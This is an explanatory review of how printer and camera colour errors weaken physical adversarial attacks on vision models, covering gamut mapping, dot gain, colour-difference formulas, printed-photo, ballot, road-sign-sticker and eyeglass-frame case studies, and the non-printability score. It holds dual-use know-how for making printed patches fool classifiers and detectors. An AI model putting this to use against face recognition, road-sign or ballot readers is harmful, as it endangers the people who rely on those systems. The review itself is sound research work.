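# Printable Colours and Printer–Camera Colour Mapping in Physical Adversarial Attacks

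## From screen pixel to printed ink to camera reading

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In computer vision, the simplest attacks edit pixel values in an image file. A physical adversarial attack instead changes the scene in front of the camera. The attacker prints a pattern on paper, vinyl or cloth and places it where the camera will capture it as part of the model's input. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang et al., 2022) divides such an attack into four steps, which are computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and attacking the model with the captured image. Colours change during both manufacture and capture, so a pattern that fools the model as an image file may fail once it is printed and photographed.

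Many printed attacks use an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed image region optimised to make a vision model err when it appears in the scene. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) traces the idea to Brown and colleagues, who showed that one bounded region can dominate a classifier's output whatever else is in view. A patch doesn't have to be inconspicuous, so its designer can choose its colours freely, though printing limits that choice.

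### The design problem

On screen, designing a patch is ordinary optimisation. The designer pastes a block of pixel values δ into a training image, computes an attack loss J that measures how far the model is from the desired mistake, and adjusts δ to reduce J. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) tried to make a detector miss stop signs. Their loss was the highest stop-sign probability in any of the detector's candidate boxes. Once that probability falls below the detection threshold, the detector no longer reports the sign.

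With a printed patch, the model f never receives δ. It receives what the printer and the camera make of δ, and the problem becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\; J\big(f(\mathrm{camera}(\mathrm{print}(\delta)))\big).$$

Here print(δ) is ink on a particular material, and camera(·) is the RGB image of that ink in its scene under some light. An attacker who skips calibration leaves out both functions and hopes that they change the patch little. Including them is difficult because the optimiser needs gradients, and a real printer doesn't provide them. One solution is to use a differentiable simulation of printing. Shrestha and colleagues pass the patch through a geometric warp and a simulated print chain, with randomly sampled ink response, substrate and lighting, before pasting it into a rendered aerial view.

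No single version of camera(·) is right, because the viewpoint and lighting change. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which replaces the single loss with its average over a distribution of transformations. At each step the program draws some at random, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or a little noise, and differentiates the loss through them. On 1,000 test images, this produced the chosen wrong class in an average of 96.4 per cent of simulated views. The same group 3D-printed a turtle, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball, which it labelled an espresso in 59. Their printer's colours varied from print to print, so they added random errors in each colour channel to the distribution. A wider distribution generally requires a larger perturbation,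 so EOT suits random variation, including camera noise and image compression, better than it suits a steady bias. If a printer always turns a certain blue into navy, measuring that shift and including it in print(δ) should weaken the attack less than optimising against every shift the blue might have undergone.

### One blue pixel

The RGB value (0, 0, 255) is the strongest blue that an ordinary image file can encode. A display makes it by lighting only its blue elements, but a printer has to make it by subtraction. Cyan ink absorbs red light, magenta ink absorbs green, and the light that the paper still reflects through both inks looks blue.

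A device profile is a data file that links a device's own colour numbers to colours defined independently of any device. The International Color Consortium (ICC), the industry body behind the standard profile format, uses a common reference space, so software can convert the image's RGB values to that space and then to the printer's values. For photo inkjets, the second conversion usually produces RGB values again. These printers have many more inks than the traditional four, and the driver controls them, so, according to the practitioner's guide *Inkjet printer profiling with Argyll and Colormunki*, the user profiles printer, paper and driver together as one RGB device.

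Ordinary inks cannot reproduce the blue (0, 0, 255). It lies outside the gamut, the set of colours that a given device can reproduce with its inks and its paper or cloth, so the profile has to substitute another colour. This is gamut mapping, and ICC profiles offer four styles of it, called rendering intents. The two colorimetric intents differ in whether they rescale colours to the white of the paper, but both leave printable colours alone and, under the rules in the International Color Consortium's *Color Management* (2004), clip the rest. The perceptual intent compresses the range of colours so that unprintable ones keep some difference from one another. The saturation intent favours vividness.

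Clipping can turn three distinct blues in a patch into one, erasing any edges between them. Compression keeps a weaker edge, but it may also shift colours that the printer could have reproduced exactly. The International Color Consortium lets each vendor decide how to do perceptual rendering and warns that different vendors' profiles are unlikely to give the same result. The same printer can therefore produce different patches from one file if the profile or a menu setting changes.

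A printer makes a partial tone of cyan by covering part of the area with dots of ink and leaving the rest bare. This pattern is called a halftone, and from a distance an eye or a camera averages it. Bugnon and Hersch, in *Recovering Neugebauer colorant reflectances and ink spreading curves from printed color images*, compute the average from the area that each combination of inks covers. Suppose the printer is to cover 80 per cent of the area with cyan and 80 per cent with magenta. If the dots fall independently, the inks overlap on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the area, a single ink covers 32 per cent, and 4 per cent stays bare. But ink spreads on paper. According to their parabolic spreading curve, a spread that enlarges 50 per cent coverage to 60 per cent also enlarges 80 per cent coverage to 86.4 per cent. The overlap then grows to about 75 per cent of the area, and the bare paper shrinks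 to about 2 per cent.

That enlargement is physical dot gain. Optical dot gain adds to it, because light can enter the paper between dots, scatter, and leave through a dot. Both darken the blue. A profile built from measured prints accounts for both, but only for the conditions of the measurement. How far an ink spreads depends on which other inks are printed in the same place, and Bugnon and Hersch's model needs calibrating for each combination of printer, halftone screen, ink and paper.

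The material also limits the printed colours. Apart from fluorescence, a print can only reflect or absorb the light that falls on it, so the white of the paper limits how bright the patch can be and tints every colour on it. Cloth soaks ink into its fibres, casts small shadows in its weave and stretches, and a profile made for photo paper does not apply to it. Many papers contain optical brighteners, which absorb ultraviolet and emit blue light. A print on such paper looks bluer in daylight than under a lamp that emits little ultraviolet. Some measuring instruments, including the one used in *Inkjet printer profiling with Argyll and Colormunki*, filter out ultraviolet and cannot measure this effect.

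The print reflects a fraction of the light that falls on it at each wavelength, and the camera's sensor sums the reflected light through red, green and blue filters. These sums depend on the lamp as well as the ink. Under a yellowish bulb, for example, a blue patch has little blue light to reflect. White balance compensates by scaling the three channels until neutral surfaces come out grey. Automatic white balance estimates the colour of the light from the picture, and a large coloured patch can bias that estimate. The camera then converts the filter readings to standard RGB, applies a contrast curve and saves the image. The model's input for the pixel that began as (0, 0, 255) comes from this saved image.

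### Putting a number on the shift

To state how far a colour has moved, researchers usually leave RGB for CIELAB, a colour space built to follow human perception. CIE's *Colorimetry-Part 6* (2014) gives the reason: in the older XYZ coordinates of the International Commission on Illumination (CIE), equal distances do not look equal. CIELAB describes a colour by its lightness L*, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and by two colour axes, a* from green to red and b* from blue to yellow. Chroma is the distance from grey,

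$$C^{*}=\sqrt{(a^{*})^{2}+(b^{*})^{2}}.$$

By the standard conversion the blue pixel sits at about L* = 32, a* = 79, b* = −108, with a chroma of 134.

The straight-line distance between two CIELAB points is the simplest colour difference. It tends to exaggerate differences among saturated colours and behaves badly among blues, and in 2001 the CIE published a corrected formula, CIEDE2000, whose result goes by the symbol ΔE00:

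$$\Delta E_{00}=\sqrt{l^{2}+c^{2}+h^{2}+R_T\,c\,h}$$

Here l, c and h are the differences in lightness, chroma and hue, each divided by a weight that depends on where the colours lie, and R_T is a correction that matters mainly for blues. Sharma, Wu and Dalal (2005), in *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula*, give programmers test pairs, including two dark blues at (22.7, 20.1, −46.7) and (23.0, 15.0, −42.6). Their chromas are 50.8 and 45.1, and they are 6.6 apart in a straight line. After weighting, l, c and h are 0.22, −1.81 and −2.59, and their squares add up to 10.03. The blue correction, with R_T = −1.25, subtracts 5.88, and the square root of the remaining 4.15 gives a ΔE00 of 2.04. Near grey, ΔE00 is instead larger than the straight-line distance. The pair (50, 2.5, 0) and (50, 3.3, 0) is 0.8 apart in a straight line and has a ΔE00 of 1.0.

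Sharma and colleagues add that the formula applies only to small differences. Printing errors often exceed that range, and ΔE00 then gives only a rough indication of the difference. Half the colours on Shrestha and colleagues' printed chart missed by more than 14 units. The method's scope, as published by BSI, the British standards body, also excludes colours that appear to emit light, which can include a patch on a screen.

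### Three colour errors

The blue pixel can go wrong in three ways, and each needs its own remedy.

A gamut error occurs when the requested colour lies outside what the printer, inks and material can produce, so no edit to the file will obtain it. A reproduction error occurs when the requested colour is inside the gamut, but unexpected dot gain, a poor profile or an unfamiliar paper turns it into another colour. A different request would have produced the right one. A camera error occurs when an instrument confirms that the printed colour is correct, but the camera records different RGB values because of its filters, its white balance or the light. A profile cannot rule out camera errors because the International Color Consortium bases its reference space on the CIE's standard human observer and, for viewing, on a booth with standard daylight at 500 lux, and a phone camera in a car park matches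 neither.

The literature often combines these effects. Eykholt and colleagues distinguish a limited gamut from unfaithful reproduction, but they assign both to a single penalty term and illustrate the problem with a photograph of a print, which also includes the camera's colour changes. *TRAP* (2026), a patch attack on robot-control models, attributes the failure of uncalibrated prints to printing, capture and illumination together, and fits one colour map to all three. Shrestha and colleagues read their printed chart with a scanner, so the scanner's lamp and sensor contribute to the distance they measured between requested and reproduced colour. A combined figure is enough for an attacker who keeps the same devices throughout, but it is less useful for working out why a print failed or whether a better printer would have prevented the failure.

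Three comparisons would separate the gamut, reproduction and camera errors. A printer profile's colorimetric tables store the device's behaviour, as ArgyllCMS's *About ICC profiles and Gamut Mapping* explains, so software can use them to predict a printed colour. If the profile is accurate, the gamut error is the distance between the requested colour and the predicted one. The reproduction error is the distance between the predicted colour and the finished print, as read by a spectrophotometer, which measures reflected light wavelength by wavelength. The camera error is the remaining difference between that reading and the camera's RGB values.

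Reproduction error looks like the easiest of the three to remove. *Inkjet printer profiling with Argyll and Colormunki* reports that manufacturers' profiles have an average error of more than 5 units in many cases. On one cheap matte paper, a profile made from a single sheet of 210 measured colours reduced the average error to 0.72 ΔE00, and using 1,680 colours on eight sheets reduced it only a little further, to 0.45. These figures come from one hobbyist and one printer, and cloth or vinyl may give larger errors, but they suggest that an attacker who prints on ordinary paper can avoid a large reproduction error.

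Attack designers have relied on three techniques. The first is a penalty for unprintable colours, such as the non-printability score (NPS). The second is a palette, which limits the patch to a finite list of colours. The third is a colour map, a function fitted to chart data that predicts the photographed colour from the digital one.

| | Gamut error | Reproduction error | Camera error |
|---|---|---|---|
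| Penalty | Discourages it, if the list of colours fits the printer | Leaves it, unless the designer knows how each listed colour prints | Leaves it |
| Palette | Prevents it, if the colours come from the same printer and material | Corrects it for the listed colours, if each comes with the request that produced it | Corrects it only if the attack camera took the readings |
| Colour map from photographs | Predicts the substitute colour but cannot supply the missing one | Corrects it to the accuracy of the fit | Corrects it for the camera and light of the chart photograph |

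The palette has to store each printed colour with the pixel value that produced it. For example, an uncorrected printer might print (0, 0, 255) as navy. If the designer adds only the measured navy to the palette and then uses it in the print file, the printer shifts the colour a second time. The optimiser should compute with the navy, and the print file should contain (0, 0, 255).

An accurate colour map is flat outside the printer's gamut, because many different digital colours there print as the same ink. If a blue is already too strong to print, for example, making it stronger doesn't change the predicted photograph. The gradient in that direction is zero, so it can't guide the pixel back into the gamut. A penalty on unprintable colours supplies the missing gradient, which is a reason to use it together with a colour map.

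### What the victim model responds to

All these remedies need a measure of closeness. ΔE00 measures how close colours look to humans, but the victim model takes in camera RGB. If a colour error changes the RGB values by a small amount Δ, the attack loss changes by roughly ∇J · Δ, where the gradient ∇J is the loss's sensitivity to each channel of each pixel. Because ΔE00 does not account for the error's direction relative to this gradient, it can give the same value to an error that raises the loss and weakens the attack, one in the opposite direction that strengthens it, and one at right angles to the gradient that has almost no effect.

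The weights in ΔE00 also follow human eyesight. In 8-bit RGB, the two dark blues from the worked example are about (15, 48, 125) and (10, 51, 119), while the two near-greys differ by little more than one level in red. The blue pair has twice the ΔE00 of the grey pair but nearly six times the RGB change. People barely notice the blue shift, but a neural network may be more sensitive to it. CIELAB is still useful in attack design when human perception matters. Athalye and colleagues, for example, included a CIELAB distance in their objective to keep the altered object looking like the original.

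Shrestha and colleagues provide some direct evidence that colour statistics track attack strength only loosely. They optimised patches from palettes with the same number of colours and the same lightness and chroma values, varying only the hues. Net attack success (the attack success rate minus the failure rate caused by an unoptimised object of the same size) ranged from 0.035 to 0.136. A colour map with a lower average ΔE00 is probably better for an attacker, but running the victim model on photographs of the print would settle the question.

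## Small perturbations printed without colour correction

In an early experiment, reported in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made very slight changes across the whole of ordinary photographs, rather than adding a patch. They printed the altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the prints with a phone, and ran the results through the classifier that the changes had fooled on screen. They used no colour profile and deliberately designed the changes without accounting for the printer or camera, to find out how many of the adversarial examples would still fool the classifier.

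The perturbation could change each red, green or blue value by at most ε levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The printed images used ε values from 2 to 16, and even at 16 most people would see only faint noise.

### The photo experiment of 2016

The victim was Inception v3, a classifier for photographs in 1,000 classes. Kurakin and colleagues computed perturbations for it by three methods. The fast method needs only one gradient:

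$$X_{adv}=X+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X,y_{true})\big)$$

Here J is the classifier's loss on the true class, so the attacker wants to increase it. Each colour value changes by the full ε in whichever direction raises J. The basic iterative method changes each value by one level at a time, recomputes the gradient after each step and keeps the total change to each value within ε. At ε = 16 it takes 20 steps. The least-likely-class method takes the same small steps towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability for the clean photograph.

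The least-likely-class method was much stronger than the other two on the image files. At ε = 16, it cut the model's accuracy to 1.0 per cent, compared with 28.4 per cent for the basic iterative method and 36.3 per cent for the fast method.

Kurakin and colleagues printed sheets of clean and perturbed images at 600 dots per inch with default settings. They photographed the sheets in normal indoor light with a hand-held phone pointed roughly straight at the page. A program located QR codes in the corners of each sheet, straightened the photograph and cropped out the images. They discarded any photograph in which the program missed a code, and lost no more than 10 per cent of the images in any experiment this way.

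Their measure of the damage is the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that stop working after a transformation such as printing:

$$d=\frac{N_{recovered}}{N_{fooled}}$$

N_fooled is the number of images that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed. N_recovered is the number of those that it labels correctly again in the photograph of the print. Suppose the model labels eight of ten clean images correctly, and the perturbation fools it on five of the eight. If printing restores the correct label for two of the five, d is 2/5, or 40 per cent. If the model also mislabels the print of an image whose perturbed digital version it labelled correctly, the accuracy on the prints falls but d does not change.

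For randomly chosen images the destruction rates were as follows.

| ε | Fast | Basic iterative | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

Each cell began with 102 images, but its percentage is based only on those that fooled the classifier. The fast method at ε = 16 had about fifty, so 12.5 per cent is roughly six images. Differences of a few percentage points between neighbouring cells therefore mean little, but the methods rank in the same order in every row.

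The clean images on each sheet serve as a control, because printing alone causes some mistakes. With the fast method at ε = 16, the model's accuracy was 49.0 points lower on perturbed files than on clean files, and 43.4 points lower on perturbed prints than on clean prints, so nearly all of the effect survived printing. With the least-likely-class method, the gap shrank from 78.4 points on files to 11.1 on prints at ε = 16, and from 70.6 to 1.0 at ε = 4. This method was the most effective on files but the least effective on prints. Even these results overstate how well it survived printing, because they count any wrong label, whether or not it is the class that the attacker chose.

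Kurakin and colleagues also tried to give the attacker an advantage by selecting images that the model labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed, with at least 80 per cent confidence in its top answer. This selection lowered the destruction rate from 12.5 to 5.1 per cent for the fast method at ε = 16, but raised it from 40.4 to 60.0 per cent for the basic iterative method. High confidence before printing therefore did not indicate that an iterative perturbation would survive printing.

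### Why the subtler perturbations did worse

Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the finer perturbations that iterative methods find, which depend on exact combinations of pixel values. The fast method changes every value by the full amount allowed, following a single gradient. It succeeds only where such a crude change is enough, and a somewhat distorted version of that change will often be enough too. An iterative method adjusts its direction after every step and can find a narrow region of pixel values that produces a wrong label. Many of its changes are smaller than the limit. Small printing errors can then move the image out of that region.

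To find out which part of printing destroys adversarial examples, Kurakin and colleagues applied simpler transformations to 1,000 images on a computer, with ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5 per cent of the examples made with the fast and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20 per cent of those made with the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90 per cent of the examples made with the iterative methods. This suggests that small perturbations fail mainly because detail is lost, at least when the colour change is mild. However, brightness and contrast adjustments poorly approximate a printer whose errors vary by colour, such as one that turns a saturated blue into navy but leaves greys unchanged.

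The paper presents its survival rates as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by modelling the camera. Later work mostly did model the camera, and combined this with larger changes over a smaller area. Shrestha and colleagues list eyeglass frames, road signs, patches against person detectors, and printed clothing as examples. Such attacks often have to achieve more than an arbitrary wrong label out of 1,000, which may partly explain why *TRAP*, ten years later, reports that patches designed only on screen generally fail in print.

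### Grey levels on a laser printer

Printing an image on an office colour printer and photographing it with a hand-held phone can change both the hues and the viewpoint, among other things. Printing in black and white on a laser printer and scanning the page flat avoids hue errors and fixes the viewpoint. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used this setup to study whether classifiers that read the answer bubbles on paper ballots could mistake a blank bubble for a filled one. The images were greyscale and measured 40 × 50 pixels. The researchers trained the classifiers themselves and, to their knowledge, no voting machine uses them.

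A printer with only black toner makes grey by dithering, which means printing a pattern of black dots. Mahmood and colleagues printed at 1,200 dots per inch and scanned at 200, so each scanned pixel covered 6 × 6 = 36 printer dots. In the simplest case, the printer can change the grey of that pixel only by adding or removing whole dots, each worth about 7 levels on the 0–255 scale. A perturbation of 16 levels is therefore a little over two dots, and one of 4 levels is about half a dot.

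A printer cannot print half a dot, so if the attacker darkens a group of pixels by 4 levels each, dithering adds a dot to roughly every second pixel. The dither pattern and the neighbouring greys, rather than the attacker's optimisation, determine which pixels get the extra dot. The print therefore roughly preserves the average darkness of the area but not the pattern from pixel to pixel. The error is worse in practice because toner spreads and many printers cluster their dots in cells that may be wider than a scanned pixel.

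The scans came out darker and noisier than the files, even though Mahmood and colleagues had corrected the scanner's tones with an ICC profile. A small neural network that had labelled every unperturbed test file correctly got only 75.0 per cent of the printed versions right. Mahmood and colleagues therefore put a denoiser in front of each classifier. The denoiser, a neural network trained on 10,000 pairs of images from before and after printing, brought the small network's accuracy back to 100 per cent. The attack took the classifier into account but not the denoiser.

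All six models misread every perturbed file at ε = 16, the smallest tested strength at which this happened. After the 500 images were printed, the share still misread varied greatly from model to model.

| Model | Clean prints misread | Perturbed files misread, ε = 16 | Perturbed prints misread, ε = 16 | Perturbed prints misread, ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 15.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
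| Small convolutional network | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-20 (convolutional) | 0.6% | 100% | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| Twins (transformer) | 0% | 100% | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 0% | 100% | 86.4% | 100% |

On average about a third of the effect survived, but no model was near the average. A plausible explanation for the linear classifier's result is that its score is a weighted sum over all 2,000 pixels, so random dithering errors in single pixels tend to cancel while the intended changes add up. The classifier was also unreliable to begin with, misreading 15.2 per cent of the clean prints. The result for Twins is harder to explain, because its error rate stayed at about 16 per cent from ε = 4 to ε = 64, although a stronger perturbation should cause more errors. Mahmood and colleagues call this unexpected. The cause may be some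 feature of the prints or the denoiser that has little to do with the attack's strength.

The denoiser also makes it impossible to attribute the whole loss to printing, because it blurs the image, which weakens small perturbations. The published comparison covers only unprinted files without the denoiser and prints with it. Running the unprinted perturbed images through the same denoiser would have shown how much of the loss it caused.

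### Dithering without a printer

Digital experiments can test dithering separately from the rest of the printing process. *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposed Floyd–Steinberg dithering as a defence. This method rounds each pixel to an available level and passes the rounding error to neighbours that it has not yet processed. Rounding removes small changes, and the passed-on errors disturb the pattern of any that remain.

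*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of levels available per colour channel. A standard iterative attack that changed each colour value by at most 3 out of 255 cut the accuracy of a classifier built on the vision model DINOv2 from 94.9 per cent to zero. Dithering the attacked images to three levels per channel restored accuracy to 87.8 per cent. Accuracy was 41.7 per cent with ten levels and only 7.9 per cent with twenty.

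With twenty levels, most of the attack's effect remained, even though the levels lie about 13 units apart, more than four times the largest change the attacker made. This is probably because dithering passes on the rounding error, which keeps local averages close to the original. By comparison, a moderately strong blur without dithering restored accuracy to 88.6 per cent.

In the simplest case, the laser printer in the ballot experiment could produce 37 greys for each scanned pixel. If Belousov and colleagues' result applies here, dithering alone should have left much of the perturbation intact, and blur from the toner, the scanner and the denoiser would account for more of the loss. This is only a guess, because the models and images were different, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole drop to dithering.

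Belousov and colleagues also tried an attack that, much like EOT, optimises over random resizing, flipping and noise. Its perturbations survived blurring better than those of the standard attack, although blur was not among these changes. After blurring, the classifier was right on 69.7 per cent of the images from this attack, against 88.6 per cent for the standard attack.

Printing also removes fine detail from images that contain no adversarial perturbation. Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *Printed and Scanned*, printed and rescanned 5,687 face images with the printer's default colour profile. Most were morphs, in which software blends the faces of two people into one portrait. Morph detectors rely on fine traces of the blending. The average equal error rate of eight detectors, which is the error rate at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally common, rose from 11.00 to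 41.85 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The blended facial features are much coarser than those traces, and the printed morphs still fooled face-recognition systems. Scanning at 600 instead of 300 dots per inch made little difference, so a sharper scan did not recover the traces. The error rate of one detector that analyses spatial frequencies rose from 5.10 to 77.51 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Printing had apparently added texture that caused this detector to misclassify images, as well as removing the texture it relied on.

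### A road-sign sticker with the wrong blue

The clearest suspected colour error involves a sticker with large coloured areas. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) designed stickers to make a road-sign classifier read a stop sign as a chosen target sign. It optimised each design for the share of views in which the classifier gave the target label, under random changes in viewing angle, distance, brightness and sharpness.

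Three printed designs were tested on a real stop sign, with 70 photographs taken in each lighting condition. The sign was also filmed from an approaching car, and every tenth frame was analysed.

| Target sign | Simulated views | Indoors, lights off | Indoors, lights on | Outdoors | From the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 km/h | 86% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 100% | 97.5% of 40 frames |
| Pedestrians | 79% | 97.1% | 85.7% | 100% | 82.1% of 39 frames |
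| Turn left ahead | 80% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0% | 19% of 42 frames |

The turn-left design had a blue area over the letter P of "STOP" that looked very different in the photographs. Many of its pixels were (0, 0, 255), which ordinary inks cannot reproduce. Feng and colleagues say that blue was harder to print than other colours, and they hypothesise that the colour error made the sticker fail.

Their simulated lighting had a blind spot for exactly this colour. They modelled changes of light with gamma correction, which scales each channel to run from 0 to 1 and raises it to a power:

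$$x_{out}=x_{in}^{\gamma}$$

With γ between 1/3.5 and 3.5, a blue value of 200 can become anything from about 109 to about 238. But (0, 0, 255) never changes, because its channels scale to 0 and 1, which stay the same when raised to any positive power. The optimisation therefore modelled this blue, the least printable in the design, as unaffected by any change in light.

Feng and colleagues partly tested their hypothesis. Darkening the outdoor photographs on a computer raised the success rate from 0 to 52.9 per cent. Lowering the brightness and raising the contrast of the video frames increased it from 19 to 47.6 per cent, and the attack then succeeded in all of the last 11 frames, when the car was closest. They conclude that much of the failure can be attributed to the blue.

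The edits show that the recorded colours or tones mattered, but they altered the whole picture. Darkening also changes the red and white of the sign, and it may offset glare or overexposure. The same ink succeeded in 55.7 per cent of the indoor photographs and in none of the outdoor ones, so a printing error alone cannot explain the outdoor failure, and sunlight or the camera must have contributed. A printing error could explain why the indoor rate fell short of the simulated 80 per cent, since the other two designs exceeded their simulated rates indoors.

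Comparing the three designs doesn't isolate the effect of the blue either, because the failed design differed from the successful ones in its target as well as its colours. The program starts each sticker from pixels of the target sign, and German turn-left signs are blue.

A better control would change only the blue area. Feng and colleagues could have taken the photographs in which the attack failed, replaced the printed blue with the designed blue, adjusted for the light in each scene, and run the classifier again. If the attack then succeeded, that would have suggested the printed blue caused the failure. They could also have put the photographed blue into the digital design and checked whether the simulated 80 per cent fell sharply. To separate the effect of the ink from that of sunlight, they could have photographed a sticker with a more accurate blue beside the original, in the same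 light and with the same camera settings.

They tried adding a penalty for unprintable colours to the optimisation, but it often left too few colours to find a good attack. They give no figures for this.

### Telling a colour shift from lost detail

Suppose that an attacker raises one pixel by 8 levels and lowers its neighbour by 8. If printing and photography together flatten the contrast by a quarter, the photograph contains changes of +6 and −6. The pattern is weaker, but its shape is intact. For a single colour channel x, with a function g for what the printer and camera do to it, the change δ becomes

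$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)\approx g'(x)\,\delta.$$

A smooth colour shift therefore rescales a small perturbation. It erases the perturbation only where g is flat, as for colours outside the gamut. If the dots, the lens or the scanner blend the two pixels, their perturbations of +8 and −8 average to zero, and a colour map that corrects each pixel separately cannot recover them.

Kurakin and colleagues' digital tests suggest that blending is the main reason faint, finely patterned perturbations fail. The ballot experiment is consistent with this, but because it used a denoiser, it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to printing. Lost detail is less likely to explain the result for Feng and colleagues' sticker. They designed it on a 32 × 32 pixel grid and enlarged it to 244 × 244, so each original pixel became a block seven or eight pixels wide, and their simulated views already included blur.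 Colour and light are therefore probably the main causes, but it isn't clear how much each contributed.

A colour shift can also weaken a sticker, because the sticker may depend on a particular colour. For example, a blue area can make a stop sign resemble a blue turn-left sign only if the camera records something close to that blue. A faint perturbation does not have this problem, because the photograph it sits on changes along with it and classifiers tolerate moderate changes of tone in photographs.

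Printing the same file at two sizes and photographing both from the same distance would help distinguish lost detail from colour errors. In the larger print, each designed pixel covers more printer dots and more of the camera's sensor, so lost detail should return, but an error in the blue would remain. Counting altered pixels would not distinguish the two. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that 99.34 per cent of pixels differed on average between digital patches and their prints, but a uniform shift of a single level would also have altered nearly all of them.

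## Printed eyeglass frames and the non-printability score

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterns on eyeglass frames to fool face-recognition networks. They wanted an attack that bystanders would not notice, and patterned glasses attract little attention. They accounted for the printer's limits in two ways. During the optimisation they penalised colours that the printer could not produce, and afterwards they corrected for colours that it printed inaccurately. They named the penalty the non-printability score (NPS), and later patch attacks often reuse it.

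### Glasses instead of faint noise

Sharif and colleagues wanted the network to mistake the wearer for anyone else (dodging) or for one chosen person (impersonation). On image files, they achieved both every time by changing the whole face by an average of only 1.7 levels per pixel. When they printed and scanned a perturbation, however, the average error was 22.9 levels, more than thirteen times as large. The errors also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38.2. A printer that reproduces most colours fairly well but is far off on those outside its gamut would produce such errors, although the paper doesn't break them down by colour.

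Glasses allow much larger changes over a smaller area. The frames cover about 6.5 per cent of the network's 224 × 224 input image (some 3,260 pixels), and the attacker can give those pixels any colour. In tests on image files, the coloured frames succeeded in every dodging attempt. They also succeeded in every impersonation attempt against two of the three networks, and in 91.67 per cent of attempts against the third, which recognised 2,622 celebrities.

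The printed glasses had to be tested on people the networks could already recognise, so the researchers trained one network on ten people, half of them from their own laboratory, and another on 140 celebrities and three of the researchers. The networks correctly identified the person in 97.43 and 96.75 per cent of held-out photographs, respectively.

The attack starts with frames of a single solid colour and pastes them into 30 to 50 photographs of the wearer. At each of up to 300 steps, the program shifts the frames by up to three pixels, rotates them by up to four degrees, and changes their colours to reduce

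$$\sum_{x\in X}L(x+r,\,t)\;+\;\kappa_1\,TV(r)\;+\;\kappa_2\,NPS(r).$$

X is the set of photographs, r is the pattern on the frames, and L is low when the network outputs the target identity t. The total variation TV sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it discourages fine detail that a camera would lose. The weights κ₁ and κ₂ were 0.15 and 0.25. A full run took more than four hours on a laptop, and the researchers did not search widely for better weights.

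### Thirty colours from a photograph

To find out which colours were printable, Sharif and colleagues printed and photographed a palette that covered a fifth of the RGB colour space at uniform spacing. The photograph contained at least 10,000 different RGB values, which they treated as the printable set. Comparing every pixel with the whole set at every step would have been slow, so they represented it with 30 colours, chosen to have the least variance in their distances from the full set. They report that the 30 colours worked well but do not compare them with a larger selection.

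Later accounts disagree about whether the palette was measured from the printer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), describes the photographed palette, but Shrestha and colleagues write that the score uses a fixed reference palette "rather than a measurement of the printer used". The original paper supports the review. It doesn't name the printer when describing the palette, but the only printer it mentions is the Epson XP-830 inkjet that printed the frames on glossy photo paper. A later paper by the same researchers describes the score as a measure of how close colours are to those that "our printer" can produce.

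Sharif and colleagues therefore measured a printer and used the measurement during optimisation ten years before Shrestha and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had done so. Sharif and colleagues' constraint was looser, since it was a penalty based on 30 representative colours. Shrestha and colleagues' description does fit a designer who copies somebody else's list of colours and prints on a different machine. It is also unclear how complete the 2016 calibration was, because Sharif and colleagues don't say whether the palette was printed on the same glossy paper as the frames, or photographed with the Canon T4i used to photograph the wearers.

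The correction for printing errors was a separate step. Sharif and colleagues built a map m from each requested colour to the colour that the printer produced. For each pixel p of the finished design, they then printed the request p̃ that minimised

$$|p-m(\tilde p)|.$$

Suppose the design calls for the muted blue (0.2, 0.25, 0.5), with channels scaled from 0 to 1, and the printer makes blues too dark. If sending the printer (0.25, 0.3, 0.65) produces the muted blue, the print file should contain (0.25, 0.3, 0.65). The researchers don't explain in the paper how they measured m or how much it reduced the average error of 22.9 levels.

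### Multiplying the distances or keeping the smallest

Let d₁, …, d_K be the straight-line distances in RGB from a pixel x to the K colours on the list. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues multiplied them:

$$NPS_{product}(x)=d_1\,d_2\cdots d_K$$

The score of a whole pattern is the sum of its pixels' scores. If a pixel matches any listed colour, its distance to that colour is zero, so the product is zero.

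Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, kept only the smallest distance:

$$NPS_{nearest}(x)=\min_k d_k$$

They credit the score to Sharif and colleagues without mentioning that the formula has changed. The original product formula is still used, for example in *Ti-Patch* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2024). Two papers that report an NPS may therefore mean different quantities.

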